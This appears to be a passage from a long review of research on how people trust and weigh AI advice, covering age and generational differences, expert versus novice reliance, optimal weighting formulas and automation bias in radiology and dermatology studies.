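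Each participant asked a simulated chatbot 20 prewritten questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. One question was whether it is safe to take Topamax with Tylenol. Some participants only read the replies, which were fixed in advance, while others also heard them in a computer-generated voice. The chatbot referred to itself either as "I" or as "the system". After each reply, participants rated its accuracy, the risk of relying on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated how trustworthy and how humanlike the chatbot was.

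Gen Z trusted it least. Their odds of giving a higher trustworthiness rating were 36% below the average across the four generations (odds ratio 0.64, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.76). Gen X's odds were 24% above the average, and the other two generations did not differ significantly from the average. Women made up 71% of the Gen Z group and 54% of the Baby Boomers, and the groups differed in ethnicity. The result held when the researchers adjusted for gender, race, ethnicity and education.

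Accuracy ratings, by contrast, were lower at both ends of the age range, with odds ratios of 0.76 for Gen Z and 0.80 for Baby Boomers, and higher in the middle, at 1.38 for Millennials and 1.20 for Gen X. As far as the researchers knew, all of the chatbot's answers were accurate, so the low ratings were too sceptical, and the study can't show whether the same scepticism would have protected people from wrong answers. It also measured trust rather than reliance, since participants had no decision to make.

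Older participants were more likely to say they would check answers about medication and health, while younger ones were more likely to say they would check answers about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people have more at stake in medical questions because they tend to have more illnesses and take more drugs. If so, the difference in checking medical answers would be an age effect.

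The argument for generations is based on how well different statistical models fit the data. For each rating, the researchers compared a model that used the four generations with one that used age in years. They scored both with the AICc, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Rating | Model with the better score | Gap in AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trustworthiness | Generation | 2.9 |
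| Humanlike qualities (combined score) | Generation | 3.0 |
| Accuracy of each answer | Generation | 20.1 |
| Competence | Age | 4.5 |
| Honesty, good intentions, knowledge and lack of bias (combined score) | Age | 7.5 |
| Risk of relying on each answer | Age | 9.6 |
| Willingness to check each answer | Age | 17.4 |

Under the usual interpretation, a gap of 2.9 means the data support the better model about four times as strongly as the other, a modest advantage. The scores favour age for more of these ratings than they favour generation.

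The more striking gap of 20 for accuracy arose because the age model could fit only a straight line, which can't be low at both ends and high in the middle as a curved age effect can. In a single survey, "generation" is just age divided into four bands, so the comparison was between four steps and a straight line. The steps fit better, which shows that the relationship isn't straight, but it doesn't show whether people will keep their ratings as they get older.

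A fairer test would compare the four bands with a smooth curve and look for sudden changes at the boundaries, for example between ages 26 and 27. Even a sudden change could come from a stage of life, such as starting a career. The boundaries are also rather arbitrary. Cohn and colleagues start the Millennials in 1981 and Gen Z in 1997, while Bell uses 1980 and 1995 and says there is often little reason to choose particular start and end points.

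The data are also older than the 2026 publication date suggests. They come from an experiment with 2,165 people, first reported in May 2024 in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), which still called Google's chatbot Bard. The age bands suggest that the data were collected in 2023, when the oldest members of Gen Z, born in 1997, turned 26 and the youngest Millennials turned 27. An earlier abstract of the generational analysis, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), lists slightly different bands, so this date is approximate. If it is right, the participants gave their ratings within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and the oldest of the "young" group are now 29.

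### A Polish survey with the opposite result

*Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 adults in Poland in March and April 2026 and found that trust in AI fell steeply with age. Among the 880 who had used AI for health questions, average trust on a five-point scale was 4.09 at ages 18 to 24, 4.21 at 25 to 34, 2.91 at 35 to 44, and 1.76 at 65 and over. The correlation between age and trust was −0.76, which is very strong for an attitude survey. The 20-country survey of trust in algorithms, by contrast, found only a tiny decline with age.

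The recruitment method makes these figures hard to interpret. The first author posted invitations on her Instagram account, which was mostly about AI, and asked the owners of 15 other accounts with 8,000 to 73,000 followers, on subjects such as fashion, travel, parenting and humour, to share them. Eventually 101 accounts did. People aged 65 and over made up 4.6% of the sample, compared with about 25% of Polish adults, and only 33 of them had used AI for health questions. Older people who find a survey about chatbots through Instagram are unlikely to be typical of Polish pensioners, though it isn't obvious whether they would trust AI more or less.

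Wójcik and colleagues tested how much the sample's make-up affected their results by reweighting it to match the Polish population by age and sex, and in one version also by education. Average trust fell from 3.25 to between 2.80 and 2.94. Reweighting corrects for having too few older people in the sample, but not for those people being unusual for their age, so it can't confirm the age gap. The researchers acknowledge that selection may have affected the size, and possibly the direction, of the relationship between age and trust.

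The shape of the decline also fits neither explanation well. Average trust drops by 1.30 points between the 25–34 and 35–44 groups, more than it drops between the 35–44 group and the oldest group. Gradual ageing is unlikely to cause such a sudden drop. Nor does the drop fall at a generational boundary, since the line between Gen Z and Millennials ran through the 25–34 group in 2026.

High trust also had limits. The survey asked whom people would trust more if a doctor's diagnosis contradicted an earlier suggestion from AI. Of the 1,044 respondents, 94% chose the doctor, 6% were undecided and none chose the AI. Some respondents reported acting on AI's advice, including 144 who had skipped a medical visit because of it. Age did not significantly predict this once the researchers controlled for trust and other characteristics. That doesn't show that age is irrelevant to behaviour, because trust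 was so closely tied to age in this sample that controlling for trust removes much of any effect age might have had.

People born between 1997 and 2001 belonged to the least trusting group in the American experiment and to the most trusting group in the Polish survey. A fixed trait of their generation can't explain both results. The two studies differed in country, year, questions and recruitment, any of which could explain the contrast. Cohn and colleagues also found mixed results in earlier research. Younger adults trusted voice assistants more than older adults did in one study, but trusted automation, self-driving cars and virtual assistants less in others.

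### Young people use AI most but don't trust it most

Larger surveys with better samples give consistent results about who uses AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a representative February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults and compares chatbot use with 2024.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use, 2024 | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Chatbot use, 2026 | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
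| Expect AI to affect society negatively (2026) | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Expect AI to affect society positively (2026) | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |

The rise in use is mostly a period effect. The 50–64 group spans 15 years of age, so over two years only about 13% of its members leave at the top and make way for younger people. Even if none of the leavers had used chatbots and all the newcomers did, use would have risen by about 13 points, but it rose by 17. Many of the same people must have started using chatbots. (Pew changed the wording of its question between the two surveys, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.)

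Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. A person can find a chatbot handy for looking things up and still worry about what AI will do to jobs, so neither young people's chatbot use nor their pessimism shows how far they follow AI's advice.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked 1,090 US adults in November 2025 how much they trusted information from AI. The share with some or a lot of trust was 55% at ages 18 to 29, 42% at 30 to 44, 55% at 45 to 59 and 50% at 60 and over. Each group probably contained only a few hundred people, so the difference between 50% and 55% could easily be chance, but the dip at 30 to 44 is harder to attribute to chance. NORC suggests that Millennials are sceptical because they have seen technology bubbles burst, but the survey did not test this.

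The ranking of generations by trust changes from one survey to the next, whereas it should stay roughly the same if each generation had a settled level of trust. Gen Z gave the lowest trust ratings in the American data from about 2023, but the 18–29 group tied for the highest in NORC's survey two years later. Millennials gave the simulated chatbot's answers higher accuracy ratings than average, but the age group that roughly matches them was the least trusting in 2025. These comparisons are rough, because rating specific answers isn't the same as saying how much one trusts AI in general, but they count against treating either result as a permanent feature of a generation.

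People who use AI more also tend to trust it more. In NORC's survey, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in it, compared with 20% of those who never used it. If users at every age trusted AI at the average rate for users, and non-users at the average rate for non-users, about 55%, 51%, 52% and 44% of each age group would trust it, from youngest to oldest. Trust in the youngest group is almost exactly at this level, while it is lower than expected among people aged 30–44 and slightly higher among the over-60s. There is therefore little sign that trust generally declines with age beyond what differences in use could explain, although we can't tell from the survey whether using AI makes people trust it or trusting it makes people use it.

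Attitudes within a generation can also change quickly. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of Gen Z, found that AI use was levelling off while optimism declined. Gizmodo reported from the same survey that the share who believe AI helps people finish work faster fell by 10 points in a year, to 56%, and the share who believe it speeds up learning fell by 7 points, to 46%. Neither ageing nor birth cohort is likely to explain changes that large within a year.

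### Has aversion to algorithms faded?

*Not all AI is created equal*, the consumer meta-analysis, has the longest record of change. The average preference for humans over AI was d = −0.47 in studies from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 in those from 2015 to 2019, and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. Judgments of competence changed most clearly, from −0.51 before 2010 to 0.02 in the latest group, which is effectively no preference. Behavioural responses went from −0.71 to −0.19. The figures for the earliest years are uncertain because they rest on only 14 of the 440 effects. The latest studies date from 2023, so most of this change came before chatbots were in wide use.

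This trend could reflect either period or cohort. If researchers in 2017 and 2022 both recruited people averaging 34 years of age, the later participants were also born about five years later. But cohort differences would have to be implausibly large to explain the trend alone. A change of 0.30 standard deviations in about five years is 0.06 per birth year, so people born 40 years apart would differ by about 2.4 standard deviations within any one study. Experiments that compare younger and older adults find no difference close to that size.

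Researchers in 2022 also tested different systems on different tasks from researchers in 2012, and people may have been right to think that AI had improved. The meta-analysis found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so part of the trend could come from better research methods. The decline is decent evidence that aversion isn't fixed, but it doesn't show how much any individual changed their mind.

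### Which studies could settle the question?

The most useful study would repeat the same advice-taking experiment every few years with people aged from about 20 to 80, and measure both weight on advice and how well they reject wrong advice. Existing surveys that repeat their questions mostly ask about use and attitudes, and most experiments on advice were run only once. With repeated experiments, researchers could check whether high and low points move to older ages over time. If Gen Z's low trust in 2023 was a cohort effect, the dip at ages 18 to 26 should appear at 28 to 36 in 2033. If it was an age effect, it should still be at 18 to 26, but among different people. Mixed cases would still be difficult. Bell notes that a period effect can fall mainly on one age group, as war does on young men, and early chatbots might have put off young people in particular.

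To separate steady trends, researchers would have to defend an assumption about at least one of the three effects, but a range can be enough. Suppose that the 2046 survey in the worked example matched the cohort column, and other evidence suggested that ageing lowers the weight on advice by between 0 and 0.001 a year. The cohort slope would then have to lie between 0.0015 and 0.0025 per birth year, and the period slope between 0 and 0.001 per calendar year. From this, an employer could conclude that most of the gap would persist as its current staff grew older.

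*An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* (Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues, 2016) examines another option, which is to measure the mechanisms through which age, period or cohort has its effect. For age, these might include working memory, processing speed and confidence. If researchers measured every mechanism through which ageing affects reliance, they could estimate the age effect from those measurements and then estimate the period and cohort effects from the remaining variation. The method requires a complete list of mechanisms, which is hard to achieve because the tests of memory and reasoning used so far explain so little of how older adults treat advice.

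Researchers can't randomly assign birth year, but they can vary some of the experiences that differ between cohorts, such as familiarity with AI. They could give randomly chosen people of every age several months of practice with the same AI system, then compare their reliance on it with that of people who had no practice. If the age gap was smaller among those who practised, unfamiliarity would explain part of it, and employers could reduce the gap by giving workers practice.

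## Do experts take less algorithmic advice than novices, and is that a mistake?

Skill at a task is different from practice with an AI system. In most experiments that compare experts with novices, the experts take less algorithmic advice. That is a mistake only if the advice would have improved their decisions, which is hard to establish. A loan officer who has assessed thousands of applicants may know things that a credit-scoring model doesn't include, so overruling the model could show either stubbornness or good judgment.

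### The national security experiment

In the best-known comparison, Experiment 4, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and 301 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone guessed the weight of the person in the photograph from Experiment 1A and estimated the probability of each of three events, then received advice and answered again.

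| Question | Advice | Outcome | Error of the advice (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does this person weigh? | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | – |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
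| Will the UK formally start leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

The advice on the three events came from a public forecasting tournament. Some participants saw it labelled as an algorithm's estimate, and others saw the same numbers labelled as the average of the tournament's forecasters.

Across the four tasks, the professionals gave advice much less weight than the online participants did (d = 0.60). As in the earlier experiments, the online participants gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than from people, while the professionals heavily discounted it under either label. The two groups' responses to the label differed by a small but statistically significant amount (p = 0.025, d = 0.23). The professionals therefore resisted advice in general and showed no particular dislike of algorithms.

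Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident forecast that turns out wrong. The professionals and the online participants were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human. When it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the online participants were more accurate (p = 0.042 for the interaction). Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals hurt their accuracy by ignoring the algorithm.

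Three events are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as the advice on one of them was badly wrong. Someone who adopted the advice on all three would have had an average Brier score of 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. On the sanctions question, the advice was 12% and the sanctions happened, so moving to the advice made people less accurate unless they had started below 12%. Moving from 40% to 12% would have worsened a person's score from 0.72 to 1.55. The 12% forecast may still have been reasonable, since the sanctions came two days before the deadline, but three outcomes are too few to distinguish good forecasts from lucky ones. The scores are also based on people's final forecasts, which depend on where they started as well as how far they moved.

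The groups differed in more than expertise, as Logg and colleagues acknowledge. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the online participants, and the professionals' average age was 46, compared with 39 for the online group. Not all of the professionals forecast often. They rated how often they made forecasts at work at 3.73 on average, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.29 for the online group.

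Logg and colleagues asked the professionals two questions from their own field and two from outside it. If expertise explains why the professionals relied so little on advice, they should have discounted it more on sanctions and Brexit than on a stranger's weight. The main analysis averages over all four tasks, so it doesn't test this.

Other comparisons do suggest that experts take less algorithmic advice than novices. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which practising attorneys gave less weight to advice about verdicts than law students did. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI investment advice, the 88 people with more investment expertise rated the AI higher on moral trust than those with less expertise did (d = 0.41), but moved less towards its advice on every behavioural measure. This is another case in which higher trust accompanied lower reliance.

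### When is a low weight correct?

How much weight an expert should give to advice is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a person and an algorithm both estimate some number. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. Let s be the standard deviation of the person's errors and a that of the algorithm's. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of the error in the final estimate is

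(1 − w)²s² + w²a²

This is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − w)s² + 2wa², equals zero. Solving for w gives

best weight on advice = s² / (s² + a²)

The table applies this to an algorithm whose errors have a spread of 10. In the last two columns, the person's errors and the algorithm's have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent.

| Spread of own errors | Best weight, independent errors | Spread of final errors | Best weight, correlated errors | Spread of final errors |
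|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (novice) | 0.8 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 (as good as the algorithm) | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 5 (expert) | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

If the expert's errors are independent of the advice's errors, the expert should move only a fifth of the way to the advice. Moving halfway, which is good policy with advice from a random peer, would give the final errors a spread of 5.6, worse than the 5.0 from ignoring the advice. A study could therefore find weights of 0.8 among novices and 0.2 among experts even if both groups used the advice perfectly.

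This arithmetic doesn't fully excuse the national security professionals. Averaging many people's forecasts usually cancels out much of their individual error, so the tournament's advice would probably have deserved a fairly high weight over a long series of questions. Ignoring it would have been justified only if the professionals were very good forecasters, and three events are too few to show whether they were.

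Errors are rarely independent in practice. A doctor and a diagnostic model may both read the same scan and be misled by the same shadow. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the formula becomes

best weight on advice = (s² − ρsa) / (s² + a² − 2ρsa)

When a person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the algorithm's, the expert in the table should ignore the algorithm, because its answer is a noisier version of the expert's own, while the novice should adopt the algorithm's answer outright, because the novice's own answer is the noisier one.

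Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) develop a more general model of this problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define the value of AI advice to a person as how much it would improve on the person's own information if they used both as well as possible. They then subtract a penalty for using the advice badly. The mistake they study is correlation neglect, in which people count the same evidence twice because they don't recognize that the advice draws on the same sources as their own view. In the example above, an expert who overlooks the correlation of 0.5 and gives the advice a weight of 0.2 ends up with a spread of 5.3, slightly worse than having no advice. Amin and colleagues show that when the overlap is large enough, even informative advice can make decisions worse.

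The best weight to give the advice also rises as AI improves. If the algorithm's spread falls from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5, with independent errors, the best weight for the same expert rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8. An expert who kept giving advice a weight of 0.2 would have a final spread of 4.0 with the newest system, compared with 2.2 at the best weight. Low reliance that was right for one generation of AI can therefore be a mistake with the next, even if the expert has not changed. Amin and colleagues go further and conclude that if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person with AI advice.

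### Tutors and quiz players

The average weight experts give to advice doesn't show whether they reject the right advice. Two newer experiments measured both errors, rejecting good advice and following bad advice, although neither is a clean comparison of experts with novices.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Praise counted as effective if it linked the student's success to effort and avoided empty phrases such as "good job". Participants judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with it, in four versions of the interface that differed in how the AI's advice was explained. The researchers set the AI to be right 80% of the time. The table averages the four versions.

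| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Others, no AI | Others, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on cases where the AI is wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Wrong on cases where the AI is right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |
| Right overall | 70% | 72% | 71% | 76% |

(Chen and colleagues report over-reliance of 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for the others, and under-reliance of 19.5% and 13.1%. Those averages include the round without AI, which makes them less useful as measures of reliance.)

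The tutors resisted the AI's advice more often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong. This made them less accurate, because the AI was right in four cases out of five. If each group had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as they did here, the tutors would have been more accurate than the others with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. There is little sign that the tutors were better at telling right advice from wrong. They agreed with the AI on 82% of the cases where it was right and 70% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 12 points, compared with about 10 points for the others.

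The tutors' expertise at this task is doubtful. Without AI they were no more accurate than the online participants, perhaps because everyone had just completed a short training module on effective praise. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the online participants. So the experiment may show what happens when people have an expert's professional identity but not an expert's advantage in accuracy. Under the formula, such people have no reason to take less advice than anyone else. Both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

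The quiz players that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI, Take the Wheel* had much clearer expertise. The 23 players, several of whom had appeared on national game shows, formed nine teams and competed in two trivia tournaments. On one type of question, each team agreed on a first answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59% of the time. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, more than the 78% they would have achieved by always choosing the better of the two AI answers. When their first answer was wrong and an AI had supplied the right one, they failed to adopt it in only 3.9% of cases. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of cases.

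These error rates are very low, but the setting helped. A player who can't recall a name may recognise it on seeing it, whereas a forecaster can't recognise the right probability. The teams also rarely faced much pressure to abandon a right answer, since at least one AI agreed with them in 604 of the 666 cases where their first answer was right. In the other 62 cases, when no AI agreed, they gave up their right answer 12.9% of the time.

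Teams did worse in the opposite situation, when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other offered the right one. They failed to switch in 64.5% of these cases, though there were only 31. Correlation neglect would produce roughly this result, since teams would treat an AI that made the same mistake as independent confirmation.

The tournament had no novice teams, so it can't show whether experts rely on AI less than novices do. Comparisons among the nine teams don't settle this either, because Gor and colleagues describe strong teams as especially prone to overconfidence in one place and better calibrated in another. They also report that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. The results do show that experts can accept a lot of AI help and benefit from it when they can check the answers. It is a separate question whether experts can still catch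 errors when checking is harder, as it is for clinicians who receive wrong advice.

### Overconfidence, attachment or private information?

Experts might give advice little weight because they overrate their own accuracy, because they prefer their own judgment even when they know it is worse, or because they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. The first two would make low reliance a mistake, while the third could make it sensible. (Professionals may also override advice to protect their reputation, but that motive should matter more at work than in an online experiment.)

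Under the formula, overconfident people give algorithmic advice too little weight. Someone whose errors have a spread of 10, but who believes it is 5, will give an algorithm as accurate as they really are a weight of 0.2 when the best weight is 0.5. The most relevant evidence from real experts comes from Martin (2026), *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, which reanalysed data on 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Martin measured each radiologist's calibration, meaning how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy on cases without AI.

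AI raised the radiologists' average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated gained more, by about 0.49 percentage points for each standard deviation of calibration (p = 0.026), which is small but nearly as large as the average gain. Less accurate radiologists also gained more once Martin accounted for calibration, as one would expect if they had more to learn from the AI.

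However, Martin's measure treats underconfidence and overconfidence as equally bad. With a measure that separates the two, more confidence relative to accuracy still went with smaller gains, but the result could be chance (p = 0.12). The analysis also measures how much radiologists gained from AI, not how much weight they gave it. It supports the idea that poor self-knowledge prevents experts from using advice well, but doesn't show that overconfidence explains why they take less of it. For that explanation to hold, experts would also have to be more overconfident than novices, which can't be tested with a sample of only radiologists.

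In the quiz, teams that were confident in a wrong first answer failed to adopt the right one from an AI 16.9% of the time, against 1.1% for teams that were unsure. This is not necessarily further evidence of overconfidence, because the comparison includes only cases in which the team was wrong. The teams' confidence was usually a good guide, since they were confident in 632 of their right first answers and unsure about only 34. Keeping a confident answer was often sensible, and will sometimes fail even for people who judge their own accuracy perfectly.

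Attachment to one's own judgment is harder to isolate. In Logg and colleagues' Experiment 3, fewer people chose the algorithm when the alternative was their own estimate. Participants given that choice rated their confidence, on average, at 3.72 out of 5 in the algorithm and 2.86 in their own estimate, yet 34% chose to have their bonus depend on their own estimate. Some of them may have preferred their own judgment while believing it to be worse, but the averages can't confirm this, because the people who chose themselves could be the same people who rated themselves higher. Participants also chose before making any estimate, so they were not attached to a particular number. They were ordinary online participants, and attachment would have to be stronger in experts to explain the gap between experts and novices.

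The private-information explanation makes a more distinctive prediction, which is that experts should rely less on an algorithm mainly in cases where they know something extra. For example, a national security official might have had private knowledge about cyber sanctions, but not about the weight of a stranger in a photograph.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesises that people instead average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight every time, whether or not they have valuable information of their own. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, summarises that paper's result: people relied too much on algorithms when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when they were less valuable. If experts behave like this too, they waste some of their private information. The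 weight they give to advice might be about right on average, but too high in some cases and too low in others.

A better test than comparing average weights would be to give experts extra information in a random half of cases, tell them that the algorithm doesn't have it, and see whether they rely on the algorithm less in those cases. Lower reliance only in those cases would support the private-information explanation, while equally low reliance in all cases would point to overconfidence or attachment. Asking experts to estimate their own accuracy and the algorithm's would then help to separate those two, because overconfident experts would rate their own judgment too highly, whereas attached experts would rate it correctly and follow it anyway.

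### What if the AI gives advice less often?

If people rely little on advice partly because of how they see themselves, changing how an AI system gives advice might affect how much they rely on it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI that sometimes declines to advise. The analysis covered 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good.

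For one group, the AI advised on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input to be beneficial. In fact, they chose two of the middle four decisions at random and had the AI display "No advice available" on those. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its recommendation.

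| | AI always advises | AI sometimes declines |
|---|---|---|
| People who see themselves as expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" here were people who scored high on a questionnaire about their own financial skill, not finance professionals. When the AI always gave advice, they accepted its recommendation about half as often as everyone else. Some of that reluctance was harmless, because the AI sometimes recommended one of two good options to a person who had already chosen the other.

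Among self-perceived experts, acceptance was 15 points higher with the AI that sometimes declined. The 5-point drop among everyone else could easily be chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.016 with controls). Accuracy on the first answers did not predict who responded well to the selective AI, so perceived skill seems to have mattered more than actual skill.

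The selective AI seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than raised it. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases where self-perceived experts had first chosen a bad option. Before the two versions of the AI diverged, acceptance was similar, at 57% with the AI that always advised and 61% with the selective one. Afterwards, it fell to 41% with the AI that always advised and was 67% with the selective one. The later gap was significant (p = 0.013), but neither group's change over time was, and the analysis included only 182 decisions.

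Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the mental effort confident people spend reconciling the AI's recommendations with their own judgment. Self-perceived experts reported less mental burden with the selective AI (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But this explained only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the effect must have come from something else. Irritation may have played a part, since on the two decisions where the selective AI gave no advice, the other version recommended an alternative even to people who had already chosen well. They found no link between the number of such disagreements and later acceptance, though with so few self-perceived experts they could have missed one.

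The AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, so accepting more of it could do no harm, and the results don't show whether self-perceived experts would also have accepted more wrong recommendations. A real system would decline to advise when it was uncertain, not at random. Its remaining advice would then be more accurate on average, so by the formula even a true expert should give it more weight.

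## Does expertise protect people from wrong AI advice?

Experts get some protection from wrong advice simply because they follow less advice overall. It would be more useful if expertise helped people reject wrong advice while still accepting right advice. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong suggestions and recorded how they responded.

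### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, though the review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

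| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists in the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Even they gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI suggested the wrong one.

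The same figures suggest that very experienced radiologists accepted right suggestions about as often as everyone else but were more selective about wrong ones. They accepted 82% of the right suggestions and at most 55% of the wrong ones, while inexperienced radiologists accepted 80% of the right suggestions and at most 80% of the wrong ones. The figures for wrong suggestions are upper limits because some of the radiologists' errors may have been categories that the system hadn't suggested.

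It is harder to tell how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because the radiologists read every mammogram with a suggestion. Nobody knows how well they would have done without one on the 12 mammograms where the suggestion was wrong. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 40% of those right and very experienced ones 90%, the wrong suggestions made each group lose about half of its right answers. In that case, the very experienced group did better because they knew more, even though they were about as easy to mislead.

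*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem by having nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without it. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst). The researchers had picked these real mistakes from the system's routine use.

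The three inexperienced readers said there was certainly no aneurysm at the marked place in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it (p = 0.002 for the change in ratings). With AI, they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three moderately experienced readers said there was certainly no aneurysm in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be chance. For the three very experienced readers, the number was 19 both times.

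This is the clearest sign that experience protects people, but it comes from only three readers at each level. All the inexperienced readers were under 31 and all the very experienced ones were over 35, so the study can't separate the effects of experience and age. The AI also helped the inexperienced readers a lot overall, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. The radiographers also trusted AI less than the students did, so they may have resisted wrong feedback partly because they resisted all feedback. That kind of resistance can also lead people to reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts were less likely than non-experts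 to fix a wrong decision after a correct suggestion.

### Explanations for lay people and for doctors

The suggestions in the mammography experiment were only categories, whereas a chatbot gives reasons. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested the effect of adding reasons. The 623 lay participants looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI system gave its own answer, which was right for ten photographs and wrong for two.

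Participants saw the AI's answer in one of four forms. Some saw only the answer and a confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that mattered most, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers gave it the AI's answer and asked it to explain that answer, so when the AI was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong diagnosis.

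| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the AI's answer alone, a written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by about 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. By those figures, explanations raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The extra harm from wrong explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the extra overall benefit could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

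The 153 primary care physicians seemed to do much better. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, where Xu works, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

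That may be true, but the experiment gives it little support. The physicians had the different and much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, with a list of 445 conditions to help them type. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the lay people, who chose between two options. Wrong advice could therefore lower the physicians' accuracy by at most 11.5 points, while the lay people's fell by 21. The physicians' accuracy also would not fall if they replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong one. And physicians who are right about one time in nine rarely have a correct diagnosis to check the explanation against.

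The physicians also didn't follow the AI very closely when it was right. The AI was right on about four photographs in five, but with its help the physicians' first choice was right only about a third of the time. They therefore put its diagnosis first on at most about two-fifths of the photographs it got right. They may have seemed resilient to its wrong advice partly because they relied little on any of its advice.

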